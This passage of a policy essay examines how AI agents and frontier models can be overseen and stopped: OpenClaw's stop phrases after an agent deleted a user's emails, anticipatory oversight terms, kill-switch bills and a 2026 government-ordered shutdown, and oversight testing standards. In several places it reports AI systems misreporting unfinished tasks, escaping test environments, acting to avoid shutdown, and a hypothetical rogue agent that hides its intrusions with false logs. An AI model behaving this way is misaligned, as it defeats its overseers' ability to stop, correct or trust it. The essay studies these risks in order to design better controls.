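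If an entire chat message to OpenClaw matches a phrase on a fixed list, the software around the model ends the run, whatever the model would have done next. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, any other message goes by default to the model, which receives it at its next step and may not follow it. "Stop" and a longer plea to stop must have looked like the same instruction to Yue, but only "stop" works as a stop function, because the longer plea relies on the system that is already misbehaving to comply.

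OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the event as a malfunction. That is only partly right, because treating most messages as text for the model was a design choice. The developers soon added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases, according to release notes for a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post (OpenClaw, 2026).

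The longer list helps, but a frightened user may still type something not on it. An always-visible button would be safer and is closer to what Article 14(4)(e) describes. Typed commands can also work if users know them. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* lists "/stop". Docker's *Custom Commands*, the manual for another agent product, explains that ordinary messages wait in a queue while the agent is busy but commands take effect immediately. Even an enforced stop can be incomplete. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to end any programs it has started in the background, which makes the stop depend on the model again.

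A stop function also cannot prevent the harm that happens before someone uses it. If an agent deletes r emails per second, the user notices after t₁ seconds and the stop takes effect t₂ seconds later, the loss is

r × (t₁ + t₂)

Suppose an agent deletes two emails per second and the user notices after 20 seconds. If the user then needs 80 seconds to reach the computer and stop it, 200 emails are lost. If a stop button on the user's phone works within five seconds, 50 are lost. If the agent's account access doesn't include permission to delete, no emails are lost, even if the model stops following all its instructions.

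### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues propose that people do more of the oversight in advance. In what they call anticipatory oversight, the person responsible for an agent writes down the terms on which it may act, lets it work, inspects the results and revises the terms. The terms have four parts, which could look like this for the professor's agent.

- **Purposes**: answer routine correspondence and keep the calendar workable.
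- **Boundaries**: never forward unpublished manuscripts.
- **Considerations**: supervising students matters more than talking to journalists when the rules do not settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers**: hand the decision back to the professor before declining a third student in one week.

The last part brings back human intervention at points the professor has chosen. Its trigger counts declined requests over a week instead of treating each one separately, so it also addresses harm that builds up slowly.

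The terms must be enforced, and Baum and colleagues list three ways to do this: training that makes the model responsive to the terms, constraints built into the agent's decision process, and outside controls such as sandboxes and monitors. They also require that the terms can express reasons and exceptions, that a person can read the agent's records for patterns, and that revisions take effect quickly. They argue that these features can satisfy points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4).

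Their comparison does not cover point (b), although automation bias could easily return during inspection. A professor who has read 20 weekly reports without finding a problem has little reason to read the next one carefully. Baum and colleagues accept that the method takes a lot of time and attention and will fail if the person has no support. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation keeps tidy records of its limits and inspections while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

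The professor must also foresee the problem or learn from it afterwards. Without a trigger for student requests, the professor would discover the pattern only at the first inspection, after a week in which students had gone without supervision. That may be tolerable for meetings, which the professor can reschedule, but a manuscript leak cannot be undone. The method therefore works best with strict limits on irreversible actions.

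Enforcement may be the weakest point. Yue set a limit before the agent acted, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and the software probably dropped it when condensing that conversation. Baum and colleagues also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an inspector needs records that the agent did not write. They doubt that current agents meet their requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and the technology cannot yet support it, organisations should postpone using them.

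The proposal covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not several people sharing the supervision or agents negotiating with one another. Setting the terms is mainly the deployer's job, so the proposal's legal force depends partly on how far deployers' duties under Article 26 extend, which is disputed. A deployer that sets detailed terms might count as having substantially modified the system, which would make it the provider under Article 25.

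The proposal by Baum and colleagues offers an alternative to Elish's moral crumple zone by separating the duty to explain what happened from blame. The person who set the terms always owes an explanation to those affected, but deserves blame only if there is no justification or excuse. If the terms were reasonable and the software failed to enforce them, the provider has to answer for that failure. By this standard, Yue would have to explain why she relied on a chat instruction to protect her real inbox, and OpenClaw's developers would have to explain why neither an instruction to wait nor a plain request to stop was enough.

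## Shutdown duties for frontier AI developers

A stop phrase in OpenClaw ends one agent's run on one computer. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may have the same model working for millions of users at once, partly on other companies' servers. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and Washington have proposed requiring such developers to be able to stop the whole model. Several proposals would also let the government order a shutdown. Politicians call both the capability and the power to order its use a "kill switch", but a company may have a working stop function that no official can make it use, or be ordered to shut down a model it has no means of stopping.

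### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to imposing a shutdown duty in 2024 with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and its derivatives, such as fine-tuned versions. The model and its derivatives were covered only if the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

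The bill rightly required the stop function to exist before there was a system to stop. It was less precise about how the function had to perform. "Promptly" could mean seconds or days, and the definition excluded every copy held by someone else.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it would curtail innovation, according to the Californian news organisation CalMatters. In his veto message, he also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The bill also required safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits, as a California Assembly committee later recalled, so the veto was not a judgement on shutdown alone. Newsom convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report supported protection for whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from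 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

The law that followed, SB 53 (the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*), has no shutdown duty. It requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A developer may leave a shutdown procedure out of its framework, but if it includes one, it has to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving the government ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

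### The shutdown of June 2026

The federal government soon forced a shutdown without a law written for that purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. The letter ordered the company to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

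Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. The administration had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, that let Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that people could reproduce it on other models already in use. But the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone (Maldonado, 2026, *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*).

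Anthropic's stop function therefore worked, at least for its public services, but the company had no way to stop only what the order covered. It could have built one by checking every user's identity, which would have considerably reduced users' privacy. Nationality was a poor guide to the danger anyway, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and most foreign users had no interest in it. Blocking the jailbreak, or switching off the model's ability to write exploits, would have matched the problem better. Export control law mainly governs who receives a technology, which may explain why the government chose a ban on foreigners.

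The order came without a warning or a transition period, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe. CEPA found that the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks, the opposite of what the order was meant to do. The government lifted the order several weeks later. It is hard to tell whether it prevented any attacks.

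Lawyers also disagree about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power is more doubtful. Export rules control the "release" of technology, and a person who sends questions to a model does not receive the model itself, though they could try to build an imitation from its answers (distillation). But under the rules, handing over a program in machine-readable form does not count as releasing the technology behind it merely because someone could laboriously extract that technology. The essay questions why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

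### California's order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which put the shutdown duty back on California's agenda two years after his veto. The order convened an expert panel (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*) and gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms. According to Mills (2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*), it also responded to concerns that SB 53 relies too much on what developers attest about themselves.

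The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report makes separate recommendations for developers and for the state.

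Developers would need verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article, adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down a model in an emergency. This goes further than SB 1047, which would have allowed untested shutdown procedures.

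The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters describes this as a power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The company would therefore normally act first, which makes sense because its engineers know the system and can act within minutes. An order adds nothing if the company cannot stop the model, so the state's power depends on the shutdown capability that the developer has demonstrated.

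Two supporting recommendations matter almost as much. One would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, since the state cannot order an emergency stop for an incident it hears about two weeks later. The other would have the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies they assess. An auditor under that pressure might accept a slide presentation instead of requiring the company to demonstrate a shutdown.

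The report is not binding, but legislators took it up quickly. On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would revise SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, it includes a section on emergency shutdown, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a lower size threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix technical problems first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

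### The bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the most detailed shutdown duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others through an online service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the computing power used to develop the system is worth more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

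A covered company would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces outputs;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would have to consider a graduated scheme when writing the detailed rules. When there is credible evidence of a risk, a company might first slow the system down or disable one capability, then suspend the system, and shut it down only if those steps are not enough. Another measure to consider is moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

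If the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, it can order the company to take proportionate action. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must check compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. A shutdown under the bill therefore preserves the evidence and allows the model to be restarted.

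The bill also has weaknesses. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, the same period that California's report proposes shortening to 48 hours. They would have to maintain a stop function but not practise using it. The department would have 90 days to create the duty but 180 to publish voluntary standards for shutdown, so a company might have to build the capability three months before any guidance appeared.

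The fines would deter small companies more than large ones. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company that earns $500 million a year from its model could lose a year's revenue in 25 days. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from its model takes in about $55 million a day. If the fine were the only consequence, it would lose less by ignoring the order than by obeying it. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, so a large company's compliance might depend mainly on the court.

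The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte, relies more on disclosure and outside checks. Large frontier developers would have to publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Licensed verification organisations would assess the very largest developers. The framework must cover nine matters, including how the company responds to a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, but not the ability to shut a model down. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours and concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

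Senators were negotiating a third approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, Congress could cancel California's shutdown duty without replacing it, because a power to block a release does not ensure that anyone can stop a model already in use.

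| Measure | What it provides on shutdown | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | No shutdown duty | In force |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (California) | Developer must demonstrate shutdown; state can order it | Recommendations |
| AB 1 (California) | Section on emergency shutdown | Introduced on 7 December |
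| AI Kill Switch Act (federal) | Developer must maintain the capability; government can order its use | House bill |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Framework must cover incident response, with no express shutdown capability | House bill |
| Senate draft (federal) | Government can block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill it has not passed by then will lapse. California's legislature has just begun its session, so AB 1 has more time.

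### What a shutdown has to reach

The effect of these duties depends on where the model runs and who controls the computers there. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the organisation able to carry out a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

| What is running | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer or the data centre it rents | A law may cover only finished models |
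| Internal use | The developer | Outsiders cannot easily see whether it has stopped |
| A hosted service | The developer or its cloud provider | Harmless users lose access too |
| A customer's copy in the cloud | The customer or the data centre | The developer may have no control over it |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever holds each copy | Nobody knows where all the copies are |

Training is the easiest to stop, because developers regularly save a model's state and can resume from the last saved version. SB 1047's shutdown duty expressly covered training. The AI Kill Switch Act mentions inference and user access but not training, so whether it applies to training would depend on how the department interprets "shut down".

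Internal use is easier to overlook. A company might cut off the public while its own researchers and software agents keep using the model. The incidents in which models escaped from test environments show that a model can do harm outside the company before any customer has access. The House bill covers a company that sells one large model, and the company's duty seems to extend to its other large models, including unreleased ones. It would not cover a company that uses its models only internally, unless the department changed the definition.

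For a hosted service, the developer can block individual accounts or all of them. As with OpenClaw, the stop must not rely on the model's cooperation. In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down (TechRound, *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*).

Shutdown duties are harder to apply to copies of a model that customers run themselves. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates secret login details and sends the firm false logs. The developer's licence limits what the firm may build, but the developer has no technical means of switching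 off the agent. A shutdown duty on the developer would be useless here unless it also required the developer to keep some control over licensed copies.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download a copy of the model and run it without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down. A stop function in the accompanying software does not solve this, because whoever controls the computer can remove it.

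A developer that has published a model's weights can take down the download page and ask people to delete their copies. But if 10,000 people have the weights and 99% of them comply, 100 people still have working copies, and any of them can pass the model on to thousands of others. Deleting 99% of the copies may therefore only delay the spread, whereas blocking 99% of access to a hosted model removes most of the risk.

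A duty to stop every copy of a model would in effect prohibit open-weight release, which lets researchers examine models and companies run them without depending on one supplier. A duty limited to copies the developer controls, as in SB 1047, allows open release but also lets a developer reduce its duty by releasing the weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably have the same effect, because a company that only publishes weights might not count as offering an online service. However, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions.

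Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so human review has to come first, as it does for irreversible actions by software agents. A law could require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities and offer it as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights, while a shutdown is still possible. This would not help with models that developers in other countries have already published. For those, any stop has to come from the companies that run the hardware and networks.

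### Cutting the power

If the developer cannot or will not shut down an AI system, the next parties that could do so are the data centre operator, the companies that connect the data centre to the internet and finally the electricity supplier. Colgan and colleagues treat these as successive steps and find a weakness in each. A data centre operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time. Disconnecting a site from the internet fails unless every company that provides a connection cuts it off.

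Cutting off grid electricity may not stop an AI system. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a model can run at many smaller sites that are harder to find. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order.

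They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The criticism applies less to California's demonstration duty, which is about implementation. But a demonstration on the developer's own servers would not cover the imagined cyber agent, which runs in a rented data centre and hides its activity.

### What dependent services need

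The more services rely on a model, the more harm a shutdown can do. A hospital may use a model to summarise patient records, and a utility may use one to sort fault reports. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concerns about business continuity. Each of these services needs a fallback in place before the model is shut down.

An earlier version of the same model is the easiest fallback to arrange, because it probably works with the same software. It helps if the problem arose in the newer version, but if both versions have the same flaw, the government may want the older one switched off too. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models at once, so a customer who had chosen one as the backup for the other had no backup. A model from another company avoids this if the customer has tested it on the same work. Tasks that cannot wait also need staff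 who can do them by hand and who still practise.

Even a tested fallback may lack capacity when a widely used model shuts down. Suppose one model handles 40% of all requests, and competitors handle the other 60% and can take on a tenth more than they do now. If the first model stops, the competitors can absorb requests equal to 6% of the market, or 15% of those displaced. A fallback that works for one customer can therefore fail when every customer needs it on the same day, as remote assistance did for Waymo's cars during the power cut. Hospitals and utilities would need capacity or priority reserved in advance, because an individual customer can hardly arrange either during an emergency.

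Stopping a model abruptly can also cause harm. An agent that loses access while moving a database may leave the data split between two systems. As with heavy machinery, a controlled stop may be safer than an immediate one, for example if each agent gets 30 seconds to finish or undo its current step. But an agent that is attacking a network could do more damage in those 30 seconds. The operator should therefore be able to choose between the two kinds of stop, and software outside the model should undo unfinished work when the model itself is misbehaving.

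The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses the need for fallbacks. It lists backup systems among the measures for the department to consider and requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. It does not require hospitals or utilities to have a fallback. That duty would have to fall on the deployer, since an AI developer cannot keep extra nurses available at a hospital.

### The case for a power to order shutdown

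A company deciding whether to stop its own model faces a conflict of interest. Every hour offline costs revenue and sends customers to competitors, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. Its staff may also take too long to agree on whether the problem is serious enough to stop the model. Supporters of a public shutdown power want someone outside the company to be able to end that delay. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases the case for this power on increasingly advanced models and on agents that act independently.

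The events of June strengthen this argument because they suggest that a government that feels threatened will use whatever law it has, even one that fits badly. Without a shutdown law, the government may therefore improvise orders with no graduated measures, no duty to notify users and no fallback plan. This is why Maldonado wants Congress to clarify the authority, and a well-drafted law could restrain the government as well as the companies.

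### Triggers, authority and misuse

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have not yet settled who could order a shutdown, what it would cover or when it would be justified. The text of the AI Kill Switch Act supports this objection, especially on when a shutdown would be justified.

Under one fairly clear trigger, the government may act if a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other triggers require no harm, and they include concealing a capability from a monitoring mechanism and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the last of these might cover an agent that tidies up files it should have left alone. The government's action must be proportionate, which limits what it could do in such a trivial case,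 but the company would have to argue that an order was disproportionate after receiving it.

The triggers may also be too narrow. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Yet its sponsors cited a breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models and that TechRepublic describes as a testing scare. If a model broke out of a test and carried out an attack, the company could argue that the attack was still part of the test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the model had left. The government's reading is better, but arguing about the definition during an emergency could delay the response.

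The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold this power, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All four officials serve the same president, and no independent expert or judge would have to agree before an order takes effect.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, so a model could stay offline for weeks before a judge examined the evidence. A two-month shutdown might harm a company with one main product almost as much as losing the case, even if the company eventually won.

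For civil liberties, the narrow measures are as worrying as the broad ones. People use AI models to read, write and argue about politics, so an order to stop a model affects far more speech than an order to stop a machine. The capability to suspend particular users would also cover accounts that the government identifies as likely to break the law or merely the service's terms. The government could order such a suspension only after a covered incident, but some of those incidents harm nobody. Under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover the nonpublic information that companies submit, so a suspended user might struggle to find out why, although Congress would receive a report on each order.

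A government could misuse the power to order a shutdown without issuing an order. An official who can take a company's main product offline can pressure the company in an unrelated dispute, and the company has a strong reason to give in quietly. Court review that takes place only after an order is issued does not protect companies from threats that never lead to an order.

Another objection is that a kill switch could itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI system that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A mandatory switch could also attract hackers, who could use it to take down services that hospitals and utilities rely on. This risk depends on the design. Under the House bill, officials would send an order and the company would carry it out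 with controls it largely needs anyway. A direct government connection to every developer's servers would be much riskier, and the bill does not require one.

### Graduated measures and drills

Graduated measures address part of the criticism. Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to establish where an incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, blocking the account or its network address may be enough. If an agent has escaped without the deployer's knowledge, officials may need several broader measures and the cooperation of several companies. Following this advice in the June jailbreak would have led officials towards a fix for one capability instead of a ban based on nationality.

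But a graduated scheme does little to prevent misuse, because smaller measures are easier to impose without public attention. Stricter procedures would help more. A law could let an order lapse after seven days unless a court extended it, require the government to give the court its evidence within a day or two, and limit orders against individual users to those involved in the incident. These rules would still allow an immediate stop in a real emergency, but make it harder to keep a company offline without good evidence.

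Drills would show whether the stop function works. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for risk managers, notes that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence. It is harder to ensure that people know what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may act, and have tested the procedure. A developer could rehearse on a small share of its servers, after warning the affected customers, and measure the time from the order to the last output. It could also record which copies it failed to reach and how many customers managed to switch to their fallback.

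Shutdown time matters because a model can take many actions in a few minutes. If 100,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, together they take 10,000 actions per second, which adds up to six million during a ten-minute shutdown and 300,000 during a 30-second one. A regulator who knows only that a company has a kill switch cannot tell how many actions the agents would take before they stopped.

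## Can a provider prove that oversight works? Standards, tests and interface design

A shutdown drill gives a clear result because testers can time how long the model kept running. Measuring whether people notice and override a wrong output is harder, and Article 14 of the AI Act gives no method for it. The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, and the one on human oversight is still a draft.

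### The draft European standard

The draft, prEN 18229-3, is the third part of a series on trustworthy AI. On its page *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body BSI describes the draft's scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. The standard is mainly intended for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is mostly for providers.

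The drafting committee has changed which topics it groups with human oversight. In February 2026, according to VDE, Part 1 covered human oversight, logging and transparency. In March, a Serbian standards page, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), listed a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. The version that the German standards institute, DIN, published on 7 August covers only oversight. Comments in Germany closed on 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

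The table of contents, which DIN has published, covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open:

- **Time**: one clause deals with the reaction timeframe, and another with cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time.
- **Workload**: a clause on "overload and conflict" comes under risk management, so it is part of the provider's job.
- **Types of measure**: the draft distinguishes reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously.
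- **Measures left to the deployer**: the draft sets conditions for these and limits on the remaining risk.
- **Intervention**: disregarding, overriding and reversing an output each have their own clause, as does the transition to a safe state.
- **Remote biometric identification**: the draft covers ways to block outputs that nobody has reviewed, and ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

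The limits on remaining risk could matter most in practice. They might stop a provider from selling a weak design and leaving the employer to make up for it with more staff.

The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Both start on page 21, as does the next clause, on interpreting outputs, so the draft has less than a page on how to test for automation bias. That is hardly enough to specify an experiment with sample sizes, error types and pass marks. The rules for biometric identification take up about three pages.

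The draft's path to adoption is also unusual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards. If the public consultation ends with a positive result, the two European standards bodies can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A well-founded objection to the page on automation bias would then not change the first edition.

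The first AI standard to be completed, on quality management, did have a formal vote. Its consultation closed at the beginning of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. On 19 October, the Commission announced that the standard had been cited in the Official Journal, as the Spanish trade portal Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). If the oversight standard also takes about nine months from the close of consultation to citation, it will be ready in the summer of 2027, a few months before Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment tools.

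Outsiders find it hard to follow this work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Two international documents

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover similar ground in ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Controllability means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system works. The document's topics include whether people can observe the system's state, how control passes to someone else and at what cost, how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all this. Uber's test car failed on the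 first point because its software paused braking for a second without alerting the operator.

The draft ISO/IEC 42105 extends TS 8200 with guidance on human control and monitoring, according to the Serbian standards institute's page, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025).

| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | ISO/IEC 42105 | prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
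| Subject | Controllability | Guidance on human oversight | Requirements and guidance on human oversight |
| Intended for | Organisations that develop or use AI | All organisations | Mainly providers |
| Status | Published in April 2024 | Draft; 12-week ballot opened in November 2025 | Draft; German comments closed in October 2026 |
| Presumption of compliance with the AI Act | No | No | Once the Official Journal cites it |

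A provider can use the ideas in TS 8200 to check that control passes to a person quickly and safely. But a system can be fully controllable even if its overseer never notices a problem, so the provider also needs evidence of how well overseers perform.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways providers could collect that evidence. The first is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that someone has told the overseers about automation bias. The second is an experiment in which real overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

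A checklist is inexpensive and familiar from other product safety law, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its overseers miss most errors. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete. Langer and colleagues point out that it could go into endless detail about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

An experiment measures what the law is supposed to achieve. But it needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and its results may hold only in the setting tested. Nobody has settled how often to repeat it, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Small companies would find these experiments hardest to run, and uncertainty about what the law requires could discourage them from using AI.

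Some requirements are hard to test by either method. Fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once, so researchers cannot plant an "unfair" shortlist in a hiring tool and count who notices. They can do this with a garbled transcript because everyone agrees that it is an error. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

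They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. It would be better to choose the method according to what is being checked. A checklist is enough for features that either exist or do not, such as a stop button or a written right to override. It can't show that people resist automation bias, so that claim needs an experiment even if every item is ticked.

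A guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests a good test of oversight (AESIA, 2025). Providers would build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. A doctor might see an unsuitable insulin dose and have to notice it, mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The deployer would use the mode before the system goes live, and again to train staff. But the test could easily become paperwork, because the 32 documents the guide lists for showing compliance include manuals that describe the mode and no record of how many forced errors people caught.

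The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to update it. It generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. An experiment could test whether this advice reduces errors, since reviewing every action can also introduce them.

### A test with planted errors

Suppose the provider of the video interview tool recruits ten hiring managers and gives each of them 50 applications, five of which have a score that the provider knows to be wrong. Together the managers correct 40 of the 50 planted errors, so the measured detection rate is 80%.

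Another 50 errors might have given a different result, so the provider should also report a range. If reviewers catch a share p of n errors, a common formula, the Wilson interval, puts the ends of the range at

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 67% to 89%, so a cautious buyer would assume that managers catch about two thirds of such errors rather than 80%. If the test used 200 planted errors and managers again caught 80%, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

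The formula assumes that all 50 results are independent, but each manager contributes five, and some managers are more careful than others. If the correlation between two results from the same manager is 0.2, the 50 results give only as much information as about 28 independent ones, and the range widens to 62–91%. Recruiting more managers therefore helps more than giving the same managers more errors.

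The test must also measure false overrides, because a manager who changed every score could be credited with catching all 50 errors. Suppose the ten managers wrongly change 9 of the 450 correct scores, a false override rate of 2%, with a range of 1.1% to 3.8%. The next table applies these results to 10,000 real applications, 2% of which the tool scores wrongly.

| | Favourable ends of both ranges | Measured rates | Unfavourable ends of both ranges |
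|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 89% | 80% | 67% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Errors before review | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that the managers miss | 22 | 40 | 66 |
| Correct scores that they spoil | 108 | 196 | 372 |
| Errors after review | 130 | 236 | 438 |

If a provider published only the 80%, it would be advertising a review that increases the number of errors by 36 at the measured rates. The test is also too small to show whether review helps, since the effect could be anything from a large improvement to more than twice as many errors. To find out, the provider mainly needs more correct cases in the test, because the spoiled scores vary most between the columns.

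### Why a result may not carry over

In this test, one score in ten was wrong, compared with one in 50 in real use. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task that resembles baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A hiring manager's task is different, but a detection rate is probably too high if it comes from a test where errors are more common than in real use.

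A test with a realistic error rate takes more of the managers' time. At three minutes per application, they need 25 hours to review the 500 applications. If only 2% of scores are wrong, the provider needs 2,500 applications to include 50 errors, and reviewing them takes 125 hours. To include 200 errors, it needs 10,000 applications, which take 500 hours.

The choice of errors matters as much as their number. A provider that wants a good result can plant absurd mistakes that anyone would notice. The test would be fairer if an independent tester drew the errors from mistakes the system has really made, including subtle ones. Even then, the test would include only mistakes that someone has already discovered.

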